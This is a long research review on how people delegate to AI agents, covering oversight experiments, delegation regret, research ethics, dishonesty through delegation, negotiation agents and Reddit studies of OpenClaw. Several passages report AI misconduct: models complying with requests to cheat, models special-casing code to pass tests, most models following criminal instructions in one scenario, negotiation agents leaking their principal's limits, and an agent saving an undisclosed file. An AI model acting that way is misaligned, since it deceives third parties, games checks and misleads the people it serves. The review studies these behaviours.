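*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a clearer difference between giving users control and protecting them. In the experiment, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action, another decided only on actions that a model had flagged, and the third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

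Participants who decided about every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, those who received flagged actions blocked 54%, and those who set rules blocked 40%. After statistical adjustment, the rule-setters' rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who decided about every action (95% interval 8 to 32). Yet all three groups reported a high degree of control, and the rule-setters did not differ reliably from either of the other groups.

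The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Yan counts calling the airport to confirm a flight as overreach, but about 90% of the people asked about the call approved it, and some were probably glad of it. Participants' own earlier answers are a fairer standard for judging the approvals. Before the task, participants had said "never" to 56 of the actions that later came up for their approval, and they approved 24 of these.

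Yan later added people to the rules group alone, so not everyone was randomly assigned. The result holds without them, since the difference among the 94 people originally assigned at random was 25 points.

Oversight is easier to measure when a task has a correct answer. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 attempts, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

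People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants caught only one of the two hidden defects. On a five-point scale, they rated themselves an average of almost one point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. Researchers who have to rely on a questionnaire may therefore learn more by asking people what they checked than how confident they feel.

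A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correctly completed task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the evidence that the effect fades quickly is weak.

### Students, an email and regret

People can also object to an action even when it turns out well. To study this, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, for the same five tasks. The students rated the agent on five-point scales after each task.

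| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which files to submit for an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted the agent to ask before sending the email much more than before any other task, including the submission check, which the researchers had designed to have the highest stakes. In the submission check, the agent only gave an answer that the student could verify before acting, whereas an email reaches another person and the sender can't take it back.

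Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways, so the study can't show which difference mattered. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, with the email straight after a harmless file search, which may have made the sending more surprising. Participants weren't randomly assigned to versions of the agent, so the study can't show how much a preview would have raised trust.

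The researchers use the term "delegation regret" for dissatisfaction with an agent that did more than its user would have authorised, even if the result is good. All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task. The researchers had asked for the most confusing or risky aspect, so every student would be expected to name a problem, but it is still striking that they all named the same one.

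It is less clear that the agent had exceeded its authority. The written task was to have it draft and send the email, and one student admitted telling it to send. This student still wanted it to pause so they could approve the wording, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context". Wrong output may also have played a part, since the email task had the lowest success rating of the five.

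The schedule task is a cleaner example. The agent saved a file the task had not called for, and eight of the 20 students were surprised to find it. One complained that the agent "failed to mention" the file. The schedule itself was useful, so the complaint was about an action the agent had not disclosed.

The study therefore gives good reason to think that unapproved actions bother people in their own right, but it can't show how much, because the researchers had no rating scale for regret and inferred it from comments and success ratings. An experiment could separate the causes of regret by randomly varying whether the email contains a mistake and whether the student sees it before it goes out. If an unseen email without a mistake caused almost as much regret as one with a mistake, the lack of approval would be the main problem. If only emails with mistakes caused regret, better writing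 might be enough.

### Recording delegation as it happens

Questionnaires after a task can't capture how control passed back and forth during it. In October 2026, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, proposed reconstructing this from a log of ordinary actions. For a task *t*, a delegation trace has three parts:

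*D*ₜ = ⟨*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *r*ₜ⟩

Here *s* is the scope of what the person hands over, *o* is their oversight afterwards, and *r* is the recovery of control if something goes wrong. The researchers would also record the time pressure, the stakes, and how competent the person thinks the AI is. They would ask about trust only occasionally, to avoid interrupting the work.

In Ana's case, the scope might be choosing an evening and writing to Ben. The log might show that she opened the draft for four seconds, never looked at the calendar entry behind it, and then stopped the message when she noticed the word "clinic". Researchers need to consider the parts together, because someone who hands over a lot and steps in promptly may be overseeing the agent better than someone who hands over little and checks nothing.

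Comparing traces with trust ratings could reveal two kinds of mismatch. Some people may trust an agent and still check everything, perhaps because they will have to answer for the result. Making the agent more reliable might not make them check less. Others may distrust the agent but hand over the whole task because they lack the time or skill to do it themselves. A designer would need both records to see that these people rely on something they distrust, since a usage log alone would make them look satisfied and a trust survey alone would suggest that they avoid the agent.

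Chiatti and colleagues found evidence of the first mismatch, but only in what people said they would do. In 392 trials, 56 engineering students saw AI answers to questions about short videos. After each answer, they rated their trust and said whether, on a similar task, they would reject the AI's help, use it and check, or delegate fully. In 172 of the 217 high-trust trials (79%), they chose to check or reject the help. Only three trials combined low trust with full delegation. The students had no deadline and did not have to carry out the checks they said they would make, so people under pressure might delegate despite distrust more often.

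The researchers have not yet built or tested the logging system. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a similar but simpler experiment. In each trial, participants either delegated a question to an AI or answered it themselves. They then saw the correct answer and rated their trust again, so the experiment recorded both their choices and their trust over time.

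Researchers can also misread logs. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 62% of the task without typing when they caught a hidden defect, and 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during that time, so a researcher who took typing as a sign of oversight would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### How much harm researchers may stage

A test of an agent that leaks secrets would be most realistic if the agent actually leaked some, but Zhang and colleagues used a simulated chat, mainly because a deployed agent could do real harm. Their participants' secrets were real, but no colleague or relative ever read them. The students' email to a professor went to a test account, and the assistant in Yan's experiment spent no money.

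Research ethics rules often require this sort of caution. University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks* quotes the US federal definition of minimal risk, under which the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. Studies may exceed minimal risk if the likely benefits and knowledge justify it, but deception is more restricted. Brigham Young University's guidance, *deception and incomplete disclosure*, lets a study deceive participants only if it involves no more than minimal risk, needs the deception to answer its question, and has no practical alternative. An experimenter could therefore hide that an agent will choose the wrong dates, but could hardly hide that it will tell someone's employer about their therapy.

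Researchers usually respond by limiting the harm or by simulating the people it would affect. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied chatbots with hidden incentives to manipulate people. A review board approved the deception, and the researchers excluded extreme and illegal harms. Participants in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) believed they were reading a live Reddit discussion, but the researchers had generated the posts. They kept participants' comments off the real site and explained the setup at the end.

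Not every study is formally reviewed. ACM (2021), the main professional society for computing, notes in its policy that many countries require a review board to approve research with human participants in advance. Yan, who had no institutional funding or access to a board, ran the study without formal review. Participants gave informed consent, and the simulation used no real accounts.

These limits make it hard to know how people would behave if the harm were real. Pochampally and colleagues expect students to object more strongly when an email they haven't seen reaches a real professor, which is plausible. It is harder to predict how carefully people would check what an agent sends. They might read more carefully if their own secrets were about to reach their family. They might also read less carefully when they are busy and no researcher is watching, as participants in Cheng and colleagues'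 staged study said they would. The share of leaks people miss in a laboratory is therefore a poor estimate of the share they miss at home.

Small payments can give choices real consequences without serious harm, as in experiments on cheating through agents. It is harder to include the people an agent contacts, because a participant's real friend who receives a message from the agent never agreed to take part. Researchers could recruit pairs of friends, get consent from both, and have one friend's agent make a minor mistake, such as proposing the wrong evening. They could then ask the other friend, who is in Ben's position, what was wrong with the message.

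## How delegation changes what people do

Suppose Ana tells her agent to get as much of a work trip reimbursed as it can, and it files her personal dinner with Ben as a client meal. Ana never asked it to lie, and she has little reason to look closely at a claim that her employer has already paid. If a researcher later asks her which ethical issues agents raise, she may well mention privacy or mistakes. She is much less likely to say that the agent has made her less honest, because she may not have noticed, and saying so would mean accusing herself.

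Interviews and surveys are poorly suited to issues of this kind. The sellers in the camera study worried about how an agent's conduct would reflect on them, but a seller who hopes the agent will not mention a scratched lens has no reason to tell an interviewer. Behavioural scientists instead use incentivised tasks, in which participants' pay depends on what they do. Such a task can pay more for a false report than for a true one, and researchers who know the truth can count the false reports without relying on participants to admit them.

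### Ten rolls of a die

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, grouped into four main studies, on cheating through agents. More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

The first two studies used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported the number for each, earning one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents. One who claimed ten sixes earned 60 cents, so lying could gain at most 25 cents.

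In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 US adults to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple computer program in one of three ways.

| Who or what reports | What the participant does | Honest participants | 95% intervals (first study; second study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each roll | About 95% | 90–98%; 93–99% |
| A program that follows rules | States which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% | 67–81%; 67–84% |
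| A program that learns from examples | Picks one of three sets of example reports: honest, partly inflated, or all sixes | About 50% | 43–60%; 37–58% |
| A program with a goal | Sets a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% | 8–19%; 10–25% |

In the second study, 801 people went through the same conditions, but those offered a program could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half of those offered a program delegated, whichever kind it was. The second set of intervals for the programs covers only the people who delegated. They may differ from those who chose to report for themselves, so the first study is better evidence that the form of the instruction causes the difference. The second study shows that the pattern also holds when people choose whether to delegate.

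Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time, about the rate the researchers found. But random choice would also have put only 14% of people at "maximize profit", and between a third and a half of those who cheated chose that setting, so most people must have chosen deliberately. Still, people counted as partial cheats if they moved the dial one step away from full accuracy, which would gain them about four cents if the steps were equal. Köbis and colleagues also analysed the size of the reported numbers, which avoids this problem, and their main findings held.

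### Deniable instructions

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by plausible deniability, which here means that people can get a dishonest result and still tell themselves or others that they never asked for it. The argument has four steps:

1. People want money, but they also want to think of themselves as honest and want others to think so. Cheating therefore has a moral cost.
2. This cost is higher when people have to spell out the lie.
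3. A dial or a set of examples lets them bring about false reports without spelling one out. Rules do not, since a cheat has to state that a 1 should become a 6.
4. People should therefore cheat more with the dial or the examples than with rules, and those who write rules should be about as honest as those who report for themselves.

As predicted, honesty fell in both studies when people used the dial. It also fell when people wrote explicit rules, from about 95% to 75%, which the researchers had not expected. The total drop from self-reporting to the dial was about 80 points. Deniability may explain most of the 60 points beyond the drop with explicit rules, but something else must account for the first 20, because people who write explicit rules can't plausibly deny what they asked for.

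People may feel less responsible when a machine makes the report, even if they told it what to report. It may also matter that setting a rule takes only one decision, whereas people reporting for themselves have to lie again at each roll. The form may also have given people the idea of lying, since anyone asked which number the program should report for a 1 can infer that "1" is not the only acceptable answer.

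This last explanation could also apply to the dial. An experimenter who supplies a setting called "maximize profit" seems to permit its use, and participants may have treated the task as a game with several legitimate strategies. Köbis and colleagues repeated the dial experiment with the ends labeled "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and got similar results. The new labels still presented profit as something the program was built to pursue, so these results don't rule out the explanation.

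The interface clearly changed people's behaviour, but the evidence that it did so by easing their consciences is indirect. The researchers had predicted that more people would delegate when the interface was vague, as they might if they wanted an excuse, but vagueness made no difference to how many delegated. Perhaps people use deniability when they have it but don't seek it out. The researchers also asked about guilt, responsibility and fear of punishment, and found no clear pattern in the answers.

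A further experiment could test whether people cheated because the dial gave them deniability or because it seemed to permit cheating. Researchers could keep the dial and its labels but, before participants choose a setting, show half of them the ten reports each setting would produce next to the true rolls. If honesty rose sharply in that half, deniability would be the better explanation, but if it stayed near 15%, permission would be more likely.

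### Asking in plain words

Most people instruct an agent by typing a request rather than setting a dial. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that current agents act on vague and under-specified requests, which gives them more discretion than older automated systems had. So in the third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task in their own words, once for a human agent and once for a language model.

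When participants wrote instructions in free text, only about 25% of the instructions asked for any cheating, by the participants' own account of what they had wanted. This is close to the rate for explicit rules and far below the rate for the dial. Free text does let people hint, as one participant quoted in Scientific American did by telling the agent to do what it thought was right, then adding, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad." But an interface that allows vagueness may tempt people less than one with a ready-made vague option, because they have to write the hint themselves.

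This result also counts somewhat against permission being the whole explanation. Before writing their instructions, all participants watched short videos of honest and dishonest reporting, so they knew that cheating was possible. About three-quarters of the instructions still asked for honest reports.

Independent readers classed 40% of the instructions as dishonest, mostly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. The gap between 25% and 40% is consistent with some writers hinting at cheating and later denying it. But readers could also have misjudged clumsy instructions from honest people, and a language model classed only 26% of the same instructions as dishonest.

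The researchers found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans, though there was a small difference in the fourth study, which used a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income. They paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross and kept all of any income they hid. On average, the 695 people in the analysis wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine to declare 82.9%. Neither human readers nor language models noticed a difference between the two sets of instructions.

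The results suggest that people cheat more through an agent than in person if the interface makes it easy, and that whether the agent is human or software makes little difference. Asking people whether they would delegate would not have revealed this. Many might not choose to delegate, since 74% of participants in both studies said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future.

### What happens to a dishonest request

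A request to cheat does no harm if the agent refuses. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as agents in the die-roll task and gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the same instructions. Neither the people nor the model was told whether the instructions had been written for a human or a machine.

When the instruction called for full cheating, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93% of the time. Refusing cost the human agents money because they earned five cents for each report that matched what the writer wanted. If the writer wanted ten sixes, an agent who reported the true rolls would match only twice and lose 40 cents. Each agent handled four instructions and received the bonus for one of them at random, so a refusal cost about ten cents on average.

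When the writer wanted all the income hidden in the tax game, human agents hid all of it in 26% of cases and machines in 61%. Humans and machines each declared the full income in 35% of cases. Humans declared part of it in 39%, compared with 4% for machines. The human agents in this game therefore cheated less thoroughly than the machines, but they were no more likely to be completely honest.

The overall harm depends on how many dishonest requests people make and how often the assistant complies. If a company replaced human assistants with software, full cheating could more than double even if customers made the same requests as before. Software also makes delegation cheap, so the number of dishonest requests could rise.

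Köbis and colleagues then tested whether a warning would stop GPT-4, its successor GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from complying with requests to cheat. Without a warning, Llama complied with 79% of the full-cheating requests in the die-roll task, and the other models complied with 98%. The researchers tried a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that false reports of die rolls are dishonest, and an outright ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each message either in the hidden instructions that a provider gives a model or at the end of the user's request.

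GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of these messages. The three newer models kept complying with most of the requests unless the researchers placed the outright ban at the end of the user's request. This ban also worked best in the tax game, where most of the warnings helped but a specific reminder in the hidden instructions had no reliable effect. A user who wants to cheat won't add such a ban, so the provider would have to, and it would need to foresee every kind of cheating to write the right ban.

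### Compliance rates as history

These compliance rates are for models from 2023 and 2024, and no one appears to have repeated the measurements with models from late 2026. Evidence from other tasks suggests the rates could now be very different. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a test of 44 model versions on coding tasks in which an agent could cheat, for example by writing a special case into its code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, cheated in 97% of its episodes. GPT-6 Sol, released in September, cheated in 57%, and GPT-6.1 Sol, released the same month, never cheated. The rate for Anthropic's models fell from 80% for Claude Sonnet 5 in June to under 2% for Claude Opus 5 in July.

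A model that doesn't cheat to pass its own test might still cheat when its user asks it to. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) covers dishonest instructions more directly, using a scenario in which 16 models had orders to protect a company's profits. Twelve of them followed criminal instructions in at least half of the runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the four that resisted, although it had complied with nearly all the requests to cheat on die rolls. So a model's refusal to cover up a violent crime is poor evidence of whether it will refuse to help with lesser dishonesty, such as an inflated expense claim.

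The findings about people should stay valid longer than those about models. The programs behind the rules, examples and dial in the first two studies were very simple, and the participants' choices did not depend on a language model's capability. Better models could still change people's behaviour indirectly. If Ana learns that her agent refuses to pad her claims, she may stop hinting or pad them herself.

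### Equal goals, unequal bargains

An agent's instructions can also disadvantage other people, or the principal, without anyone cheating. Imas, Lee and Misra studied this in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) by having each participant write one set of instructions for an agent to buy a used 2020 Toyota Camry and another for an agent to sell it. The agents then negotiated with other participants' agents over several rounds.

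The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. A deal therefore created a surplus of $4,000, and the price determined how they split it. If they failed to agree, neither got any. A participant's bonus was the average surplus that their two agents won, divided by 1,000, so someone whose agents took half the surplus in both roles earned $2. Participants could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions. For comparison, other people negotiated over the same car in person.

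The bonus gave all participants the same goal, so those who ended up with less had usually fallen short of it. In an ordinary sale, Ana might accept a low price because she likes the buyer, and that wouldn't be a failure of her agent.

With the same goal and the same information, one might expect software to produce much the same bargain for everyone. In fact, outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between human negotiators. To find out why, the researchers had each agent face several opponents. Their analysis can be written roughly as

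*s*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the seller's share of the surplus when person *i*'s buying agent meets person *j*'s selling agent, and *μ* is the average share. The terms *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ measure how much better or worse than average each person's agent consistently does, and *e*ᵢⱼ is everything else, including the randomness of the language model. The people who wrote the instructions accounted for 73% of the variation, according to Bronevetsky's seminar notes on a talk by Imas (*Agentic Interactions*, 2026).

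Users' measured characteristics, such as demographics, personality and negotiating experience, explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, and the text of their instructions explained about 63%, though the two figures overlap. The agents had no information about these characteristics, so the characteristics must have affected outcomes through the wording of the instructions. The gap between men and women reversed, with the group that did worse in person doing better through agents.

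Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest that it could be a new source of inequality. In a 2025 contest between negotiating agents that MIT Sloan describes, cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, so instructing an agent well need not mean telling it to be ruthless. Some of the differences in the car market may reflect manners or a sense of fairness instead of skill. For example, a participant who thinks it greedy to take more than half may have written that into the instructions despite the bonus.

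Human negotiators most often split the surplus evenly. eLLMo, a company that sells simulated buyers, summarises the study as finding even splits in about 35% of human deals and 14% of deals between agents. The company has a commercial interest in showing that instructions matter, so these second-hand figures deserve some caution. If they are right, delegation weakened a social norm that had protected less skilled negotiators. Two people face to face may settle on half each because they are embarrassed to ask for more, while agents don't feel that embarrassment.

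People already differ in how well they haggle, so unequal outcomes alone don't make bargaining by agents less fair than bargaining by people. But the experiment shows that giving everyone the same model is not enough to give them equal representation.

### Losing without noticing

Someone who delegates bargaining to a weak agent may never learn that a better deal was possible, whereas a person who haggles badly at least hears the other side's offers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. For a week, Claude models traded on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, striking 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose deals counted. The company also ran parallel markets in which a coin toss decided whether each person was represented by its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, or its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5.

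For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were substantial, since the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that would often occur by chance.

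The fairness ratings are weaker evidence that participants found the deals fair than they appear, because the two ends of the scale meant unfair to the buyer and unfair to the seller. If half the participants thought a deal favoured the buyer and half thought it favoured the seller, the average would still be near 4. But the rankings are consistent with the ratings, and together they suggest that a survey of satisfied users could miss this kind of disadvantage.

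Anthropic found no significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively. This doesn't necessarily contradict the car experiment, because the agents got their instructions in different ways. Imas and colleagues' participants wrote whole strategies and could practise, while Claude wrote the instructions for Anthropic's employees from interviews of less than ten minutes. In Anthropic's experiment, aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but most of that difference disappeared when the company adjusted for their higher asking prices. People tell their agent what price to ask, so this adjustment may have removed part of the effect of the instructions. It may also have removed a difference in the value of the goods, and the experiment can't separate the two.

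An agent can also cost its principal money by giving away information. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models in simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds and deposits. Across all the models, 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty to the principal, though the principal would still see a completed deal. Some models often revealed the worst price their principal would accept.

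People may not choose the kind of help that earns them the most. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three bargaining games with an AI that advised them, coached them or negotiated for them. They preferred the adviser, which left them more control, but groups earned the most on average when they could have the AI negotiate for them. Those who chose the adviser may have knowingly given up money for control. The group average also does not show how members shared the gains.

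### What 25 cents can establish

Köbis and colleagues argue that experiments with stakes of a few cents are informative about real behaviour such as filing tax returns or expense claims. They cite earlier studies in which cheating at die rolls predicted fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices, as well as evidence that behaviour in the tax game resembles real tax compliance.

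These studies support using the tasks to measure dishonesty, since people who cheat in them are more likely to break rules elsewhere. But the studies concern people acting for themselves, and they don't test whether an interface that increases cheating in the laboratory also increases it outside.

Higher stakes could change the result in either direction. A false expense claim might bring Ana $80 instead of 25 cents, but she could also lose her job, and a real employer would lose the money. Participants in the die-roll task knew that the rolls appeared on a screen where the researchers could see them, which usually makes people more honest. But many people may think it harmless to take a few cents from a research budget. The tax game partly addresses this concern because cheats took money from a charity that most participants strongly supported. But it did not include the dial, so the largest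 effect of an interface comes only from the die-roll task, which had no obvious victim.

Köbis and colleagues also point to real cases, such as a rental-pricing program that the US government alleged had enabled unlawful price-fixing. Its makers had advertised it as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", a goal similar to the profit end of the dial. Such cases show that a profit goal can precede alleged wrongdoing, but not that landlords would have behaved better with a different interface.

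The laboratory results are good evidence that the form of an instruction can change how honest people are, but weak evidence of how much Ana's expense agent changes what she claims. A company could measure this effect by giving staff the agent in random order over several months and checking a sample of claims against receipts. If staff with the agent filed more false claims than those still waiting for it, the company would have found a problem that staff might not have mentioned in interviews.

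## Evidence from everyday use

People who use agents in their own lives run into problems that no researcher chose to study. In an experiment, someone has to decide in advance what to measure, as when a company counts false claims to test whether an expense agent makes its staff less honest. In early 2026, one user of OpenClaw, the agent that students tried in Pochampally and colleagues' study, found that it checked 48 times a day whether anything was scheduled, and that every check cost money. A one-hour laboratory session would probably have missed this, because the researchers pay for the software and the session ends before the bill comes.

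Everyday accounts also have weaknesses that experiments avoid. People choose how much freedom to give an agent instead of being assigned at random, so those who give it more may differ in skill, patience or the work they do. Researchers also can't choose who reports their experiences. People whose agents work without problems may never write about them, and people who don't know that an agent affected them can't report it.

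### From a million posts to 73,093

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, studied what people wrote about OpenClaw on Reddit between 31 January and 26 April 2026. They searched for the three names the software has had and collected 38,753 original posts and 1,061,555 comments. They call both "posts", for a total of 1,100,308.

A language model first picked out the posts in which people described their own experience of using OpenClaw or trying to, which left 187,479. In a second pass, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, looked in each post for one excerpt that showed something the writer cared about, and gave the excerpt up to four labels:

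- the value at stake
- the agent aspect, meaning the part of the system concerned, such as its memory or its permissions (18 categories)
- whether the value was met
- the outcome for the writer, such as time saved or money spent, if the excerpt mentioned one (nine categories)

The coding instructions give the example of a post saying "I am an absolute beginner and do not know where to start". The value is universal usability, which is not met, and the aspect is getting access to the system. The outcome stays blank because the writer mentions no consequence. "Not met" also covers values that a writer thinks are under threat or asks for and can't get.

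Ma and colleagues started with 12 of the 13 values in the 2006 chapter on value sensitive design. After reading 50 posts, they added nine more: dependability, repairability, affordability, resource stewardship, security, data sovereignty, transparency, meaningful human control and contextual integrity (whether information flows in a way that suits the setting). These nine covered 60% of the posts, so the older list alone would have left out most of what users talked about.

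Ma and colleagues left out one value, courtesy, because they considered it a matter of politeness between people, not of how users delegate. Ben's complaint about Ana's reply is arguably about courtesy. The model could also name a value outside the list, and did so in 704 otherwise usable posts. The researchers dropped these posts because they had no agreed way to classify them, although someone looking for unexpected issues might have wanted to read them first. The main analysis covers the remaining 73,093 posts, about one in fifteen of those collected.

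### Checking a language model's coding

Ma and colleagues checked the first step on 50 posts. Human readers judged that 90% of the posts the model kept were first-person accounts (precision), and the model kept 78% of the posts that the readers identified as first-person accounts (recall). The 50 posts were not a random sample, so these rates may not hold for the whole collection.

For the second step, six people working in pairs reviewed the labels on 400 posts. They agreed with the model on the value in 94% of decisions and on whether it was met in 99%. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the reviewers saw its label before making their own decision, and a box they left blank counted as agreement. The researchers had also used the same 400 posts to refine the definitions, so they did not test the model on new posts.

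Rare values are the model's weak point. It scored only 0.64 out of 1 for values on macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and then averages over the labels, so a value with three posts counts as much as one with 80. Part of the shortfall is an artefact of the calculation, which treated every differently worded correction as a new label. But the 400 posts contained no agreed example of six of the 21 values, including accountability and informed consent, so the model's performance on those six is unknown.

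Researchers can also use models to find possible cases and have people decide which to keep. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) used two models to search more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw for security problems. The models agreed on 1,218 candidates, but human readers rejected about seven in eight of them as false, leaving 162.

Reading the posts that the models selected can't recover any they missed. Akhond and colleagues checked a random sample of 200 posts that the models had rejected and found no security problem in any of them. But if 1% of all the rejected posts had described one, a sample of that size would still have contained none about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). One percent of the roughly 24,000 rejected posts is 240, more than the 162 posts the researchers kept.

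### What people wrote about

In Ma and colleagues' study, autonomy and dependability were each the value at stake in about 20% of the posts, affordability in 14%, resource stewardship in about 9%, and universal usability in about 8%. Together, these five values accounted for 70.8% of the posts. To compare rarer concerns, the researchers sorted all 21 values into six groups and looked at which parts of the agent the posts in each group were about.

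Raw percentages can mislead here, because some parts of the agent come up whatever people are discussing. Ma and colleagues therefore used an observed-to-expected ratio. For a value group *g* and an agent aspect *a*,

ratio = (share of group *g*'s posts about *a*) ÷ (share of all posts about *a*).

The "bounded reach" group concerns what the agent may access. In this group, 46.5% of posts were about environment access, meaning the files, accounts and networks open to the agent, compared with 8.2% of all posts. That is a ratio of about 5.7. The ratio would be 1 if people raised environment access equally often whatever value they had in mind.

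| Value group | Agent aspect | Share of the group's posts | Share of all posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewability | Approval and intervention | 24.6% | 2.7% | 9.2 |
| Reviewability | Logs and other records | 25.4% | 3.0% | 8.6 |
| Bounded reach | Environment access | 46.5% | 8.2% | 5.7 |
| Affordable operation | Costs and usage limits | 54.4% | 13.0% | 4.2 |
| Equitable access | Installation and login | 44.7% | 11.6% | 3.9 |
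| Dependable operation | Underlying model | 39.6% | 26.4% | 1.5 |
| Autonomous operation | Underlying model | 32.8% | 26.4% | 1.2 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that people's values are tied mainly to the conditions they set around the agent's work, such as what it may spend and when it must ask, and less to the language model inside it. The table supports a weaker claim. The model was still the most discussed part of the agent, at 26.4% of all posts, but people mentioned it in connection with almost everything. Some of the high ratios also follow from the definitions, because a post about what the agent may access will nearly always be about access, and a post about affordability will nearly always be about costs, particularly when one coder assigns both labels from the same excerpt.

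Some of these posts were positive. Values were met in 67.7% of posts about approval and 56.4% of posts about logs, compared with 54.6% of all posts. Users often mentioned an approval step because they were pleased to have one. Posts about costs had the lowest rate for any part of the agent, at 35.3%.

### Fulfilment, observed and expected

The share of posts in which a value was met ranged from 77.3% for autonomous operation to 42.8% for equitable access. Some of this spread could arise because the groups of posts cover different parts of the agent. If everyone complains about bills, a group of posts mostly about bills will have a low rate whatever value the writers have in mind.

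Ma and colleagues adjusted for this by indirect standardisation, a method that compares each group's rate with the one it would have if its posts were only as positive as other posts about the same parts of the agent. If *n*ₐ is the number of a group's posts about aspect *a*, and *p*ₐ is the share of all posts about *a* in which the value was met, then

expected number met = Σ *n*ₐ*p*ₐ,

where the sum runs over all 18 aspects. For affordable operation, 54.4% of posts were about costs, where the rate was 35.3%. They contribute 0.544 × 35.3, or 19.2 percentage points, and the group's other posts contribute about 25.2, so the expected rate is 44.4%.

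| Value group | Values in it | Met | Expected | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | Autonomy, human welfare, calmness | 77.3% | 60.3% | +17.0 |
| Reviewability | Transparency, meaningful human control, accountability, informed consent | 53.9% | 60.4% | −6.5 |
| Affordable operation | Affordability, resource stewardship, environmental sustainability | 47.9% | 44.4% | +3.5 |
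| Dependable operation | Dependability, trust, repairability | 46.9% | 56.7% | −9.8 |
| Bounded reach | Security, privacy, identity, property ownership, data sovereignty, contextual integrity | 44.4% | 55.2% | −10.8 |
| Equitable access | Universal usability, freedom from bias | 42.8% | 51.6% | −8.8 |

Autonomous operation had a rate of 77.3%, 17 points better than the 60.3% predicted from the parts of the agent its posts discussed. This adjustment works less well for affordable operation, because that group wrote 96.1% of all posts about costs and is therefore compared almost entirely with itself. Ma and colleagues attribute the group's low rate to the subject of cost rather than the values involved, but the data can't separate the two because hardly anyone discusses cost with another value in mind.

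The 17-point gap isn't good evidence that agents leave people freer. People tend to mention autonomy when an agent lets them do something new, and dependability when something breaks. Few would post about an agent that keeps answering email correctly, so the 46.9% for dependable operation doesn't mean that OpenClaw works less than half the time. The autonomy label is also ambiguous. The codebook defines autonomy as a person's ability to pursue their own goals, but one post the study quotes under this heading is about getting the software to work "autonomously". A coder could easily count praise for the agent's autonomy as a gain in the user's autonomy.

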